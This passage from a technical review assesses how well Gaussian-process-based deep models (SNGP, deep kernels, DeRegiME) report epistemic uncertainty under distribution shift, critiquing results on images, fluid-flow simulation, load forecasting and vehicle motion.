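Again, the GP was not clearly responsible, because a convolutional network with dropout and no GP performed about as well. Dropout also did not make every hybrid accurate and well calibrated. When Tran and colleagues added it to the underconfident model with a deep network, the model misclassified 82% of the 100-class images and had a calibration error of 0.53.

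*Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, Sebastian Ober's doctoral thesis, concludes that averaging over as many parameters as possible is better. The evidence supports this as a remedy for overfitting, but each forecast then needs many runs of the network, and Langevin sampling also requires storing every set of weights. This gives up one attraction of a deep kernel, which was that a single run would be enough.

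### Random encoders and features shared between tasks

Another approach keeps one network but makes its features uncertain. In the model that Liu, Ong and colleagues (2020) propose in *Deep Latent-Variable Kernel Learning*, the network gives each input a Gaussian distribution over features instead of a single point. The training bound then has an extra penalty:

E[log p(y | f)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q(u) ‖ p(u))

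Here q(z | x) is the distribution that the network assigns to the features of x, and p(z | x) is a prior over those features. An ordinary deep kernel is the limiting case in which the spread of q shrinks to zero. The KL penalty grows without bound as the spread shrinks, which discourages training from reaching that limit.

The two-point example shows how this limits merging. Suppose the kernel is an RBF with one feature, and the features of both cases have the same mean and an independent spread of 0.3 length scales. The average kernel value between the cases is then 0.92 times the signal variance, so they can be close but cannot coincide. According to the paper's abstract, a refined version performed about as well as a well-calibrated ordinary GP on small datasets and better than existing deep GPs on large ones. However, the protection depends on the prior, which does not keep unrelated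 inputs apart if it lets them share the same region.

Meta-learning uses many related tasks to decide which features are useful. *Meta-Learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato, 2022) trains one network across all tasks and fits separate kernel settings to each task by marginal likelihood. It then adjusts the network so these GPs predict held-out cases well. The objective discourages mergers that help one task only by coincidence, because they usually hurt the held-out predictions.

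Chen and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier methods in predicting molecular properties from few examples, including for kinds of molecules outside the training domain. Fitting the kernel separately for each task also allows length scale and noise to differ between tasks. The approach would suit a utility with hundreds of substations, where each substation could be a task. It would do little for a single national load series unless the series could be divided into sensible tasks.

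### What forecasters have tried

Small-batch training is the method tested most directly on time series. Al-Shedivat and colleagues used it with recurrent models, but they tested speed and accuracy, not whether the variance was too small. The tests described above of weight sampling, dropout, the conditional marginal likelihood and meta-learning used tables, images and molecules, and none involved forecasting.

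Load data could make overfitting more likely and harder to notice. Two weekly windows that start an hour apart share 167 of their 168 hours, so a year of hourly data provides thousands of training cases but only 52 separate weeks. If the test windows are a random sample from the same year, nearly every one closely duplicates a training window. A deep kernel that has memorised the year would look accurate and well calibrated. A fair test uses a later block of time, with a gap long enough that no test window overlaps a training window.

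## Experiments in which the shift is imposed

Algebra shows which changes don't affect the posterior variance, but not how much a trained model's variance rises when its inputs change. Experimenters can measure that by training a model on one kind of data and testing it on data they have altered. For a load forecaster, they might lower every reading in the test windows by 5%, then 10%, then 20%. Because they know the kind and size of the change, they can check whether the variance grows with it and whether it grows as fast as the error.

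The experiments below all test the GP under favourable conditions, because none of them imposes concept shift, to which the variance of a fixed GP can't respond. Most either impose covariate shift or use inputs that have no right label. Blurring a photograph of a ship, for example, is a covariate shift because the photograph still shows a ship. Most of the experiments also use images instead of time series.

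### The rival methods

These experiments compare GPs with four other sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that start training from different random weights. The spread of their predictions is the uncertainty.
- Monte Carlo dropout, already mentioned as a remedy for overfitting, takes the spread of one network's predictions over many runs with random units switched off.
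- The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained network. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would harm the fit and wide elsewhere.
- An evidential network has extra outputs that describe a distribution over possible predictions, including how much evidence supports them. It needs only one run.

The usual baseline is a plain classifier. Its last step, the softmax function, turns class scores into probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal, serves as an uncertainty score and takes almost no extra computation.

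In a two-dimensional example, Liu and colleagues placed a cluster of unfamiliar points far from two classes of training data. Ensembles and dropout don't measure distance from the training data, and they gave these points low uncertainty because the points lay far from the boundary between the classes. SNGP gave them high uncertainty, much as an ordinary GP did.

### SNGP on corrupted photographs

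In the original 2020 tests of SNGP, Liu and colleagues trained image classifiers on clean photographs, then tested them on clean photographs and on copies with noise, blur and other corruptions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), averaged over ten training runs. The last column shows how well each model, trained on ten classes, flagged photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, and perfect detection scores 1. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged.

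| Model | ECE, 10 classes, clean | ECE, 10 classes, corrupted | ECE, 100 classes, clean | ECE, 100 classes, corrupted | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.085 | 0.239 | 0.781 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.116 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.971 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.021 | 0.138 | 0.964 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.272 | 0.974 |
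| GP layer only | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.166 | 0.976 |
| SNGP | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.025 | 0.117 | 0.990 |

Corruption increased every model's calibration error by a factor of 2.6 to 8.7. On corrupted photographs from the ten-class dataset, the plain network had an accuracy of 72.9% and an expected calibration error of 0.153. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 88%.

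SNGP's calibration under corruption was about as good as the ensemble's on ten classes and somewhat better on 100. On ten classes, using only one of its components, spectral normalization or a GP layer, left the ECE slightly higher than the plain network's, but using both cut it by 41%. For detection, by contrast, each component alone achieved most of the improvement.

SNGP does less well on the log score. On corrupted ten-class photographs, the negative log likelihood was 1.059 for the plain network, 0.935 for SNGP and 0.815 for the ensemble. On 100 classes it was 2.756, 2.626 and 2.281. SNGP closed about half of the gap between the plain network and the ensemble on ten classes, and about a quarter on 100. The log score also depends on accuracy, and the ensemble classified more of the corrupted ten-class photographs correctly (77.9%, against 74.6% for SNGP).

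*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, states that SNGP matches a deep ensemble in calibration and detection with close to the computation of a single run. This fits the ECE figures above but not the log scores. The review adds that SNGP misses the uncertainty over which solution training could have reached, which an ensemble samples directly.

The benefit also seems to depend on the network. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) includes SNGP as a baseline on the same kind of corrupted photographs, but with a much less accurate network. From the mildest to the strongest condition, SNGP's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 50.8% and its negative log likelihood rose from 0.81 to 1.75. The plain network's negative log likelihood rose from 0.84 to 1.72, so SNGP did not protect against overconfidence there.

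### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Postels and colleagues tested in 2022 whether uncertainty methods that need only a single forward pass through one network stay calibrated under distribution shift. They wrongly say that earlier work had tested SNGP's calibration only on data like the training data. The 2020 SNGP paper also reports expected calibration error (ECE) on corrupted photographs. But the 2022 comparison covers more methods and more realistic shifts.

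They also use the word "calibration" differently. Most of the methods they compare give an uncertainty score but no probability, so there is no stated confidence to check. They therefore measure whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than right ones. Their main measure is an ROC-AUC for how well uncertainty detects wrong predictions, rather than out-of-distribution inputs.

A model can score badly on the ECE and still do reasonably well on this measure. Suppose a model classifies 100 corrupted photographs. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.99 and gets 80% of those right, and it gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.90 and gets 40% right. The ECE is very poor, at 0.345, but the ROC-AUC for telling right predictions from wrong ones is a respectable 0.71.

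The experiments used photographs and street scenes with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. For a more realistic shift, Postels and colleagues rendered driving scenes in a simulator. They trained on four simulated towns at midday, then lowered the sun step by step from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, and increased the rain in four steps. In the street and driving scenes, the model labels every pixel, for example as road or building, and each pixel counts as a prediction.

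The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing correct from incorrect predictions across all strengths of shift, averaged over five training runs. Two of the methods are density-based, meaning they fit a probability distribution to the training features and treat low density as uncertainty. DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a network with spectral normalization. MIR fits a mixture of Gaussians to features from which a second network must be able to reconstruct the input.

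| Method | Corrupted photographs, 10 classes | Corrupted photographs, 100 classes | Corrupted street scenes | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU (density-based) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
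| MIR (density-based) | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-run method that consistently beat softmax entropy. Their figures support this on three of the four datasets. On simulated driving, the most realistic test, the GP layer brought no measurable gain. SNGP scored 0.853 against the plain network's 0.854. It also scored 0.813 against 0.818 on a second measure, which compares the accuracy of the most certain predictions with that of a perfect ordering. Monte Carlo dropout also fell below the plain network on this dataset, and even the ensemble was ahead on only one of the two measures.

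Methods that detected unfamiliar images well were not always good at identifying wrong predictions. For models trained on the ten-class photographs, MIR detected house numbers with an ROC-AUC of 0.916 and photographs from the 100-class set with 0.840, but it was barely better than softmax entropy at identifying wrong predictions. DCU, a density-based method with much more elaborate training, scored 0.992 and 0.921 on detection but only 0.794 on identifying wrong predictions. SNGP's detection scores were 0.925 and 0.861, and the ensemble's were 0.937 and 0.758.

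The two goals can conflict on STL-10, one of the detection datasets. It is a separate collection of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with the training set. A good detector should flag an STL-10 photograph of a ship as unfamiliar, but a classifier may well label it correctly, in which case its uncertainty about the label should be low.

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found the same split in a larger benchmark in *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods. They tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. A plain network was hard to beat when models could decline to answer their most uncertain cases, but deep ensembles and several other methods easily beat it at detecting clearly unfamiliar images. Evidential networks did badly on both tasks.

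### What the density-based results imply for forecasting

SNGP and DDU compute uncertainty differently, but both use spectral normalization, so that constraint on the network can't explain why their results were so different. Postels and colleagues computed SNGP's uncertainty from its class predictions, and it is high when no class has a high score. DDU's uncertainty depends only on where the features lie, but features also carry information unrelated to whether a prediction is right, such as how dark an image is. A dark street scene can be far from all training scenes and still be easy to label. Postels and colleagues advise against relying purely on distance or density in feature space where calibration matters.

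That advice is awkward for forecasters, because the posterior variance in GP regression does not depend on the outcomes once the kernel settings are fixed. In this respect the variance is more like DDU's score than SNGP's, so SNGP's good results in classification may not carry over to regression. But a GP's length scale and signal variance are fitted to the outcomes, whereas a density fitted to features does not reflect how quickly the outcome changes across the feature space.

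Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on regression in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets and generated artificial outcomes from known families of random functions, so they could work out which functions remained plausible given the training data, and therefore how uncertain a model should be. They also varied how well the training data covered the inputs.

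Their target for epistemic uncertainty has two parts. For squared error it is

epistemic uncertainty = variance of the plausible functions + (their mean − the model's forecast)²

Suppose that, given the data, tomorrow's expected load has a mean of 3,200 MW and a standard deviation of 60 MW, and the model forecasts 3,280 MW. The uncertainty reported with the forecast should then be √(60² + 80²) = 100 MW. A posterior variance can at best capture the 60 MW standard deviation, because it does not include the model's bias.

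Of 17 methods, SNGP and variational latent Gaussian processes came closest to the correct uncertainty, which is the most encouraging result for GPs in regression. However, one of the three families of random functions was itself a GP, and the inputs were table rows instead of time-series windows. Most methods followed the first part of the target better than the whole. Wizgall and colleagues also argue that out-of-distribution detection is a poor substitute for this kind of test, since even perfect epistemic uncertainty may not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

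### Does a stronger constraint help?

If preserving distance makes the uncertainty estimates good, a stronger constraint should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which they rotated in steps of 20 degrees up to 180. They trained each method at several regularization strengths and correlated the strength with how well the method ranked wrong predictions as more uncertain than right ones.

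The correlation was 0.58 for SNGP and −0.30 for DDU, although both use spectral normalization. It was −0.83 for DUQ, which penalises the network when its features respond too strongly or too weakly to the input. Only MIR, which relies on reconstruction instead of distance, showed a clear positive correlation (0.76). Tests of OOD detection and results on a second dataset led to the same conclusion. The proposed explanation is that Euclidean distance between images means little.

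A simpler possible explanation for the spectral normalization results is that the argument that it prevents collapse didn't apply to any of these models. That argument needs residual blocks and a limit below 1, but the search used limits from 1 to 15 and an ordinary network with three hidden layers. The experiment therefore shows that the constraint has little reliable effect at the settings people use, but it can't show whether a network that really preserved distances would do better. For DUQ, tuning on validation data selected a penalty of zero, which removes the constraint altogether.

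### Gaussian processes designed for detection

Several papers from 2026 focus on detection, and some report almost perfect scores. In *Flow-Induced Diagonal Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Patane and colleagues (2026) put a GP-style prior on a network's weights instead of on a function of its features. A small set of inducing weights summarises the rest. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian transformed by a normalizing flow, a series of reversible transformations that can give it almost any shape.

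With a network trained on 100 classes of photographs, the method's best versions detected photographs from a ten-class dataset with an ROC-AUC of 0.999. BatchEnsemble, a cheaper form of deep ensemble, reached 0.834, and an earlier method with inducing weights reached 0.754. The new method's ECE was between 3.6% and 4.7%, which is no clear improvement on a plain network's 4.3% and worse than BatchEnsemble's 3.3%.

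The richer posterior contributes only indirectly to the detection result, because the score isn't a predictive variance. Lin and colleagues multiply a layer's features by the gradient of the loss, project the result onto the space spanned by the inducing weights, and use the length of the part left over as the score. In one histogram, the scores of familiar and unfamiliar photographs all lie between about 0.0599 and 0.0607. Such scores can still rank the photographs extremely well, but they don't directly measure how wrong a prediction might be.

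In their abstract, Lin and colleagues describe detection as theoretically guaranteed. Their proof requires a certain margin to be more than twice an error term. They observed a margin of about 0.15 and an error term of about 0.03, but they acknowledge that they can't prove the condition for unfamiliar data not seen during training, so the guarantee depends on what they observed in the datasets they tried.

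A second approach keeps the network's features frozen. *GP-Adapter* (Saito, Ogata and Hiroi, 2026) takes its features from CLIP, a large network trained on images and their captions. For each class, it fits a small GP to between 1 and 16 example images, all with the target value 1. A new image of a familiar class should have a low variance under that class's GP and higher variances under the others, while an unfamiliar image should have high variances under all of them. The spread of the variances across classes separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than the variance for the predicted class alone.

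For instance, if the lowest and highest variances are 0.1 and 1.0, the method multiplies its confidence by 1.82. If they are 0.9 and 1.0, the multiplier is only 1.05. A GP forecaster for a single load series can't use this method because it has no classes to compare.

The training targets are all equal, so maximising the marginal likelihood favours very long length scales, which would make the variance low almost everywhere. The same problem arose in the two-point example of joint training. To guard against overfitting, Saito and colleagues reject any length scale whose log marginal likelihood exceeds −5.

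Zhao and colleagues tested SIKA-GP on chatbot requests outside the system's scope. It detected them with an ROC-AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.841 and 0.849 for two older deep-kernel models. The calibration error (ECE) of all three models more than doubled under shift, from about 2% on familiar requests to more than 5% in the out-of-scope test.

*Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports that SNGP models trained on one image collection, such as white blood cells, detected images from other collections almost perfectly. This is easier than detecting a gradual change within one laboratory, because separate collections often differ in many ways at once, including staining and equipment.

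### A forecaster of fluid flow

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a deep forecasting model with a GP on its features in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They work with simulations that treat most of a fluid as a continuous medium but follow individual molecules in small boxes. The molecular part takes a lot of computation, so a neural network can replace it. If the network's uncertainty is high for an input, the program could run the molecular simulation instead.

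The network consists of an autoencoder and a recurrent network. The autoencoder compresses the velocities in a box into a latent vector of 256 numbers and reconstructs the velocities from it. The recurrent network predicts the next latent vector from the preceding ones. The GP has an RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between latent vectors. In the full model, these vectors are the recurrent network's outputs.

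The training data come from a Kármán vortex street, the regular pattern of swirls that forms behind a cylinder in a stream. Ebert and colleagues compared held-out data from the same regions with three shifted datasets:

- Distant boxes in the same vortex flow, where the swirls have weakened but the overall structure is the same.
- Couette flow, a steady flow between two parallel plates in which velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other.
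- Random numbers in a similar range to the real velocities, with no physical meaning.

Each dataset had five runs of 1,000 time steps in a box of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. The uncertainty score is an average over the predicted velocity field. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating each shifted dataset from the familiar one, first for the autoencoder alone and then with the recurrent forecaster. Laplace and dropout did poorly with the autoencoder alone and were not tested with the forecaster.

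| Method | Distant boxes, autoencoder | Couette, autoencoder | Noise, autoencoder | Distant boxes, with forecaster | Couette, with forecaster | Noise, with forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 | – | – | – |
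| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 | – | – | – |

The GP separated every shifted dataset from the unshifted data almost perfectly, including the distant boxes, which are the mildest shift and the most like a real change of conditions. It also ran faster than the ensemble. This is good evidence that distances in a forecaster's latent space can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, but there are several reasons not to treat the table as a fair comparison.

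The most serious limitation is that Ebert and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the GP's kernel. They picked the RBF kernel because it separated those data most clearly, then searched for the settings that gave the greatest separation, which led to a length scale of 10. The original settings gave variances that were closer to their ceiling and harder to tell apart. Someone using the forecaster in practice wouldn't have examples of the next unfamiliar condition and would have to choose the length scale without them. A stricter test would tune the kernel on Couette flow and noise, then report the result on the distant boxes.

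The number of runs is also small. Five familiar and five shifted runs give only 25 pairs, so an ROC-AUC based on one score per run could not be 0.998. The calculation must have used many scores from each run, and scores from neighbouring time steps in the same flow are far from independent. If the runs are the independent units, perfect separation would occur by chance only once in 252 times, so the GP's success is unlikely to be luck. But five runs are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If a threshold fixed in advance gave no alarms in five familiar runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, by the usual 95% bound.

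The ensemble dropped from at least 0.952 to at most 0.720 because Ebert and colleagues trained all the recurrent networks on the latent vectors of one autoencoder, then combined them with different autoencoders. Two autoencoders that start from different weights can encode the same flow in quite different coordinates, so many members of the ensemble received vectors in coordinates they had never learned, and their predictions could vary widely even for familiar flows. The ensemble's uncertainty was much larger when the team varied only the autoencoder than when they varied only the recurrent network. They recommend training each pair together. Until someone does, we can infer little from this result about how a properly built ensemble would compare with the GP.

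Two of the other methods were also at a disadvantage. The dropout network switched off only one unit in a thousand, because higher rates harmed its accuracy, and the Laplace approximation covered at most 30 parameters of the last layer. The evidential network, however, had an adjustment that slightly increased its separation. It did far better with the forecaster than evidential classifiers did in the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, so a method's name is a poor guide to its performance in a new setting.

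The GP gave Couette flow higher uncertainty than random noise, even though Couette flow is smooth, steady and about as simple as a flow can be. In latent space, Couette flow lies far from the training data, while the noise lies closer. This may be because the convolutional autoencoder removes rapid variations, as such networks tend to do, which would leave little of the noise to measure.

The Laplace approximation ranked Couette flow the opposite way. Its ROC-AUC of 0.004 means that almost every Couette score was lower than the familiar scores. It failed completely at detection, but the low scores might be reasonable if the network reconstructs simple flows more accurately than swirling ones. Deciding between the two rankings requires the network's errors on Couette flow, but the paper's main comparison gives errors only for the familiar data. Ebert and colleagues warn that a GP may flag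 flows that the network can predict well. Each such alarm would trigger an unnecessary and computationally demanding simulation.

### What "calibration" refers to in each study

Ebert and colleagues also report a calibration measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and a yes-or-no outcome. Because their uncertainty scores aren't probabilities, they rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and compare them with targets based on percentiles of the familiar data. The rescaled scores depend heavily on extreme values. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.5 and 1, but adding a score of 2.1 turns the first three into 0, 0.05 and 0.1.

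This Brier score also ranks the methods differently from detection performance. For the distant boxes and the autoencoder alone, with the threshold at the 25th percentile, the evidential network had a better Brier score than the GP (0.306 against 0.377) but a much lower ROC-AUC (0.615 against 0.998). A lower Brier score of this kind is therefore not evidence that the predicted velocities are within their stated margins.

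The studies use "calibration" for quantities that support different decisions:

| Study | What it measures as calibration | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Agreement between stated confidence and accuracy, on clean and corrupted photographs | Taking class probabilities at face value, on average, under similar corruptions |
| Postels and colleagues | Whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than right ones | Setting aside the most uncertain predictions for a human to check |
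| Lin and colleagues | Agreement between confidence and accuracy, reported separately from detection | Taking class probabilities at face value in familiar conditions |
| Ebert and colleagues | Rescaled uncertainty against thresholds from familiar data | Choosing a threshold for these particular datasets |

None of these measures gives the coverage of forecast intervals after conditions change, which a grid operator would need to know. The fluid-flow experiment could have measured this coverage for the real flows, because the full simulation gives the true velocities at every step for the familiar data, the distant boxes and Couette flow.

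## Forecasting tests on recorded data

In a test on recorded data, the experimenter trains the model on the earlier part of a record and scores its forecasts on the later part. Any change between the two, such as a pandemic or a wave of new data centres, affects the forecasts as it would have in practice. However, the experimenter knows less precisely what changed than in an artificial test, such as one that lowers every load reading by 20%.

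Unlike the imposed shifts, these tests can include concept shift, a change in the relation between past and future values. But nobody knows how much of each kind of shift a test period contains. A poor score could therefore come from concept shift or from variance that failed to rise on unfamiliar inputs, and a good score may only mean that little changed.

How far the test extends beyond the training data also matters. *EngressionTS* (Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty, 2026) tests forecasters on seven 24-hour windows that start where the training data end, which leaves little time for conditions to change. *DeRegiME* (Wood, Zohren and Roberts, 2026) includes a test on the Nasdaq share index that runs from December 2017 to December 2024. The training data for that test end in 2014, so they include neither the pandemic nor the inflation that followed.

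### DeRegiME: a GP on the residual, with regimes

DeRegiME (deep regime mixture of experts) splits each outcome into three parts:

outcome = neural forecast + GP residual + noise

Deep Factors has the same structure, but its GP compares covariates, while DeRegiME's GP compares learned features. A regime is a recurring state of uncertainty, such as calm or turbulent, and the model allows up to 16 of them. It produces a forecast as follows:

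1. A neural encoder reads the input window, and an output layer gives the mean forecast for each of the next 24 steps.
2. A second output layer, the gate, gives every regime a weight at each forecast step. The weights sum to 1.
3. For each regime, another layer produces four features, and an RBF kernel with its own amplitude and length scale compares them.
4. A GP with 512 inducing points uses a weighted sum of these kernels to compute the mean and variance of the residual.
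5. The noise follows a mixture of Student-t distributions, which resemble Gaussians but give extreme values more probability. Each regime has its own noise scale and tail thickness.

If πᵣ(x) is the weight of regime r for case x, and zᵣ(x) is the case's feature vector for that regime, the kernel in step 4 is

k(x, x′) = Σᵣ πᵣ(x) πᵣ(x′) kᵣ(zᵣ(x), zᵣ(x′))

Suppose there are two regimes, each with amplitude 1, and all cases have the same features. Two calm evenings with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) then have covariance 0.74, while the first calm evening and a stormy one with weights (0.1, 0.9) have covariance 0.18. A large error on a stormy evening therefore has little effect on the forecast for a calm one.

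Oddly, the formula lowers the maximum epistemic variance for unfamiliar inputs that the gate cannot assign to any one regime. The prior variance of a case is the sum of its squared weights, which is 0.82 for the first calm evening, 0.5 for a case split evenly between the two regimes, and 0.06 for one split evenly between 16 regimes. The GP's posterior variance can't exceed this prior variance. The forecast interval may still be wide, because the noise mixture for such inputs includes the turbulent regimes, but the extra width counts as aleatoric.

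### How large the improvement is

Wood and colleagues tested the model on ten datasets: four from electricity transformers and one each on electricity use, road traffic, weather, exchange rates, influenza-like illness and the Nasdaq. They used three encoders. PatchTST is an attention network that reads a series in short segments, DLinear is a linear model, and TimeMixer combines patterns at several time scales. The strongest competitor was a Student-t head, an output layer that predicts the centre, scale and tail thickness of a Student-t distribution.

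On average across datasets and encoders, DeRegiME lowered NLPD by 20.3%, CRPS by 3.0% and mean squared error (MSE) by 4.7% relative to this head. The NLPD percentage is hard to interpret because NLPD has no natural zero. With TimeMixer, the scores on the transformer series ETTm2 were −0.301 for DeRegiME and −0.106 for the Student-t head, a 184% improvement. Measuring the data in a unit 2.7 times smaller would add 1 to both scores and reduce the improvement to 22%. The average NLPD improvement over the other nine datasets is 11.3%.

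Differences in NLPD do not depend on the unit. The last two columns of the table below follow from the published scores.

| Encoder | Change in NLPD | Change in CRPS | Change in MSE | Average difference in NLPD | Datasets with lower NLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | −12.2% | −3.7% | −6.9% | −0.064 | 7 of 10 |
| DLinear | −21.2% | −5.2% | −8.8% | −0.067 | 9 of 10 |
| TimeMixer | −27.6% | 0.0% | +1.7% | −0.053 | 6 of 10 |

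The encoder with the largest percentage gain has the smallest absolute gain. The average difference over all 30 comparisons is −0.061, so DeRegiME gave the actual outcomes about 6% more probability density. This improvement is modest, and with TimeMixer, DeRegiME did worse than the Student-t head on traffic and the Nasdaq.

The models differed in their training settings as well as their output stage. Wood and colleagues trained DeRegiME without dropout in batches of 512, and the Student-t head with 20% dropout in batches of 128. They chose the dropout rates to keep the gate stable without putting the other models at a disadvantage, but such settings could easily account for some of a 6% difference.

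### Why the plain deep kernels did badly

The benchmark also includes ordinary deep kernels with a single GP and no regimes, and their results appear very poor. The table compares the RBF version with the Student-t head, both using the PatchTST encoder. For a Gaussian forecast with a constant, well-chosen variance, NLPD is ½ log(2πe × MSE), so larger errors alone should raise NLPD by half the logarithm of the ratio of the two MSEs. The last column gives this expected increase.

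| Dataset | MSE, Student-t | MSE, deep kernel | NLPD, Student-t | NLPD, deep kernel | NLPD gap | Gap expected from errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 (transformer) | 0.217 | 0.909 | 0.209 | 1.060 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Exchange rates | 0.028 | 0.268 | −0.520 | 0.666 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| ETTh1 (transformer) | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.521 | 0.665 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Weather | 0.084 | 0.089 | −0.665 | −0.281 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

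On ETTm1 and exchange rates, most of the gap comes from poor point forecasts, so these two results provide little evidence about GP uncertainty. On ETTh1 and weather, the point forecasts are about equally good, and the deep kernel's distribution around them is worse.

The lack of a neural mean would explain the deep kernels' poor fit, because the GP would have had to produce the whole forecast. The paper does not say explicitly whether they had one. Its appendix describes a separate single-kernel version of DeRegiME that kept the neural mean, and with PatchTST that version's MSE was only 9.5% above the full model's. The plain RBF deep kernel's MSE was about 163% above the full model's on average, so it is very unlikely to have had an equally effective neural mean.

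The missing mean can't fully explain the plain deep kernels' poor results, because DeRegiME's MSE rose by only 23.5% when Wood and colleagues removed its neural mean. The plain deep kernels probably also trained badly with PatchTST. On exchange rates, the RBF version's MSE was 0.268 with PatchTST but 0.027 with DLinear, slightly above the 0.026 of DeRegiME and the other output heads. On ETTm1, the two kernels tested had almost the same error with PatchTST (0.909 and 0.910), as one would expect if the predictions of both had almost stopped depending on the input. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against deep kernels in general.

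### What each part of the model contributes

The ablations give a fairer comparison. Wood and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, using PatchTST throughout, and averaged the changes from the full model over the ten datasets. The NLPD percentages have the same problem as before, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Variant | NLPD | CRPS | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kernel and one regime, neural mean kept | +73.6% | +23.8% | +9.5% |
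| Single Gaussian for the noise | +43.7% | +6.4% | +8.3% |
| No neural mean | +29.0% | +11.6% | +23.5% |
| Mixture of Student-t distributions, no GP | +23.8% | +4.3% | +9.1% |
| Mixture of Gaussians for the noise | +10.2% | +1.5% | −1.6% |
| Same noise scale and tails in every regime | +8.3% | +2.3% | −1.0% |

The single-kernel version is the closest to a standard GP on the residual of a neural forecast. Its point forecasts were slightly worse than the full model's, and its predictive distributions were much worse. It also did worse on NLPD and CRPS than the mixture with no GP, so the GP helped here only in combination with the regimes.

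Part of the single-kernel result may come from how Wood and colleagues computed the score. They define the forecast density as an average over possible values of the GP residual, so NLPD should be minus the logarithm of that average. Their appendix instead describes averaging the logarithm of the density over the residual. The difference is large when the posterior variance is much larger than the noise variance. In the one-case example at distance 2, with an outcome exactly at the forecast mean, the correct NLPD is 0.96, but the appendix's formula gives 4.68. If the code follows the appendix, the benchmark penalises every GP model for large posterior variance, even far from the data, where the variance should be large.

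None of the ablations keeps the GP's correction to the forecast while setting its posterior variance to zero, so they can't show whether the epistemic variance improved the forecasts or whether the GP helped mainly by correcting the mean. The paper doesn't report interval coverage, although the released code can compute it for each regime.

### Vehicle motion

Predicting where a nearby car will go is also a forecasting problem, over seconds instead of days. *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset* (Pustynnikov and Eremeev, 2021) describes an SNGP entry in a competition designed to test predictions under changed conditions. All training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather, while the test scenes included other places and rain or snow.

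The entry used one model to predict up to five possible paths for the next five seconds. A second model, an SNGP head on a pre-trained encoder, provided a posterior variance that was used only to rank scenes by uncertainty. To score entries, the competition replaces forecasts with the true paths, starting with the most uncertain, and measures the area under the curve of the remaining error. If replaced forecasts have zero error, a random order would give this entry an area of 7.8, half its average error. Its area was 2.619, which placed second.

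The ranking was clearly informative under a realistic shift. But both versions in the paper used SNGP, so the result does not show whether an ensemble or a simpler score would have ranked the scenes equally well. Like ROC-AUC, the measure gives no evidence about interval widths.

*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) later compared SNGP with a plain network on two other driving datasets. The models assign a probability to each of several hundred candidate paths for the next six seconds, so the task is classification. The score is the negative log likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the probability given to the candidate closest to the actual path.

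They also tested an "informed" SNGP, trained in two stages. In the first stage, the model learns which candidate paths stay on the road. The resulting distribution over the GP layer's weights is the prior for the second stage, in which the model learns which paths drivers took. The table shows how the models performed in cities that were not in their training data.

| Training city and new location | Plain network, NLL at home → away | SNGP | Informed SNGP |
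|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore; Boston | 3.69 → 3.93 | 3.38 → 3.65 | 3.31 → 3.65 |
| Boston; Singapore | 3.57 → 3.88 | 3.32 → 3.58 | 3.26 → 3.52 |
| Palo Alto; five other US cities | 3.45 → 3.65 | 3.11 → 3.37 | 3.06 → 3.35 |
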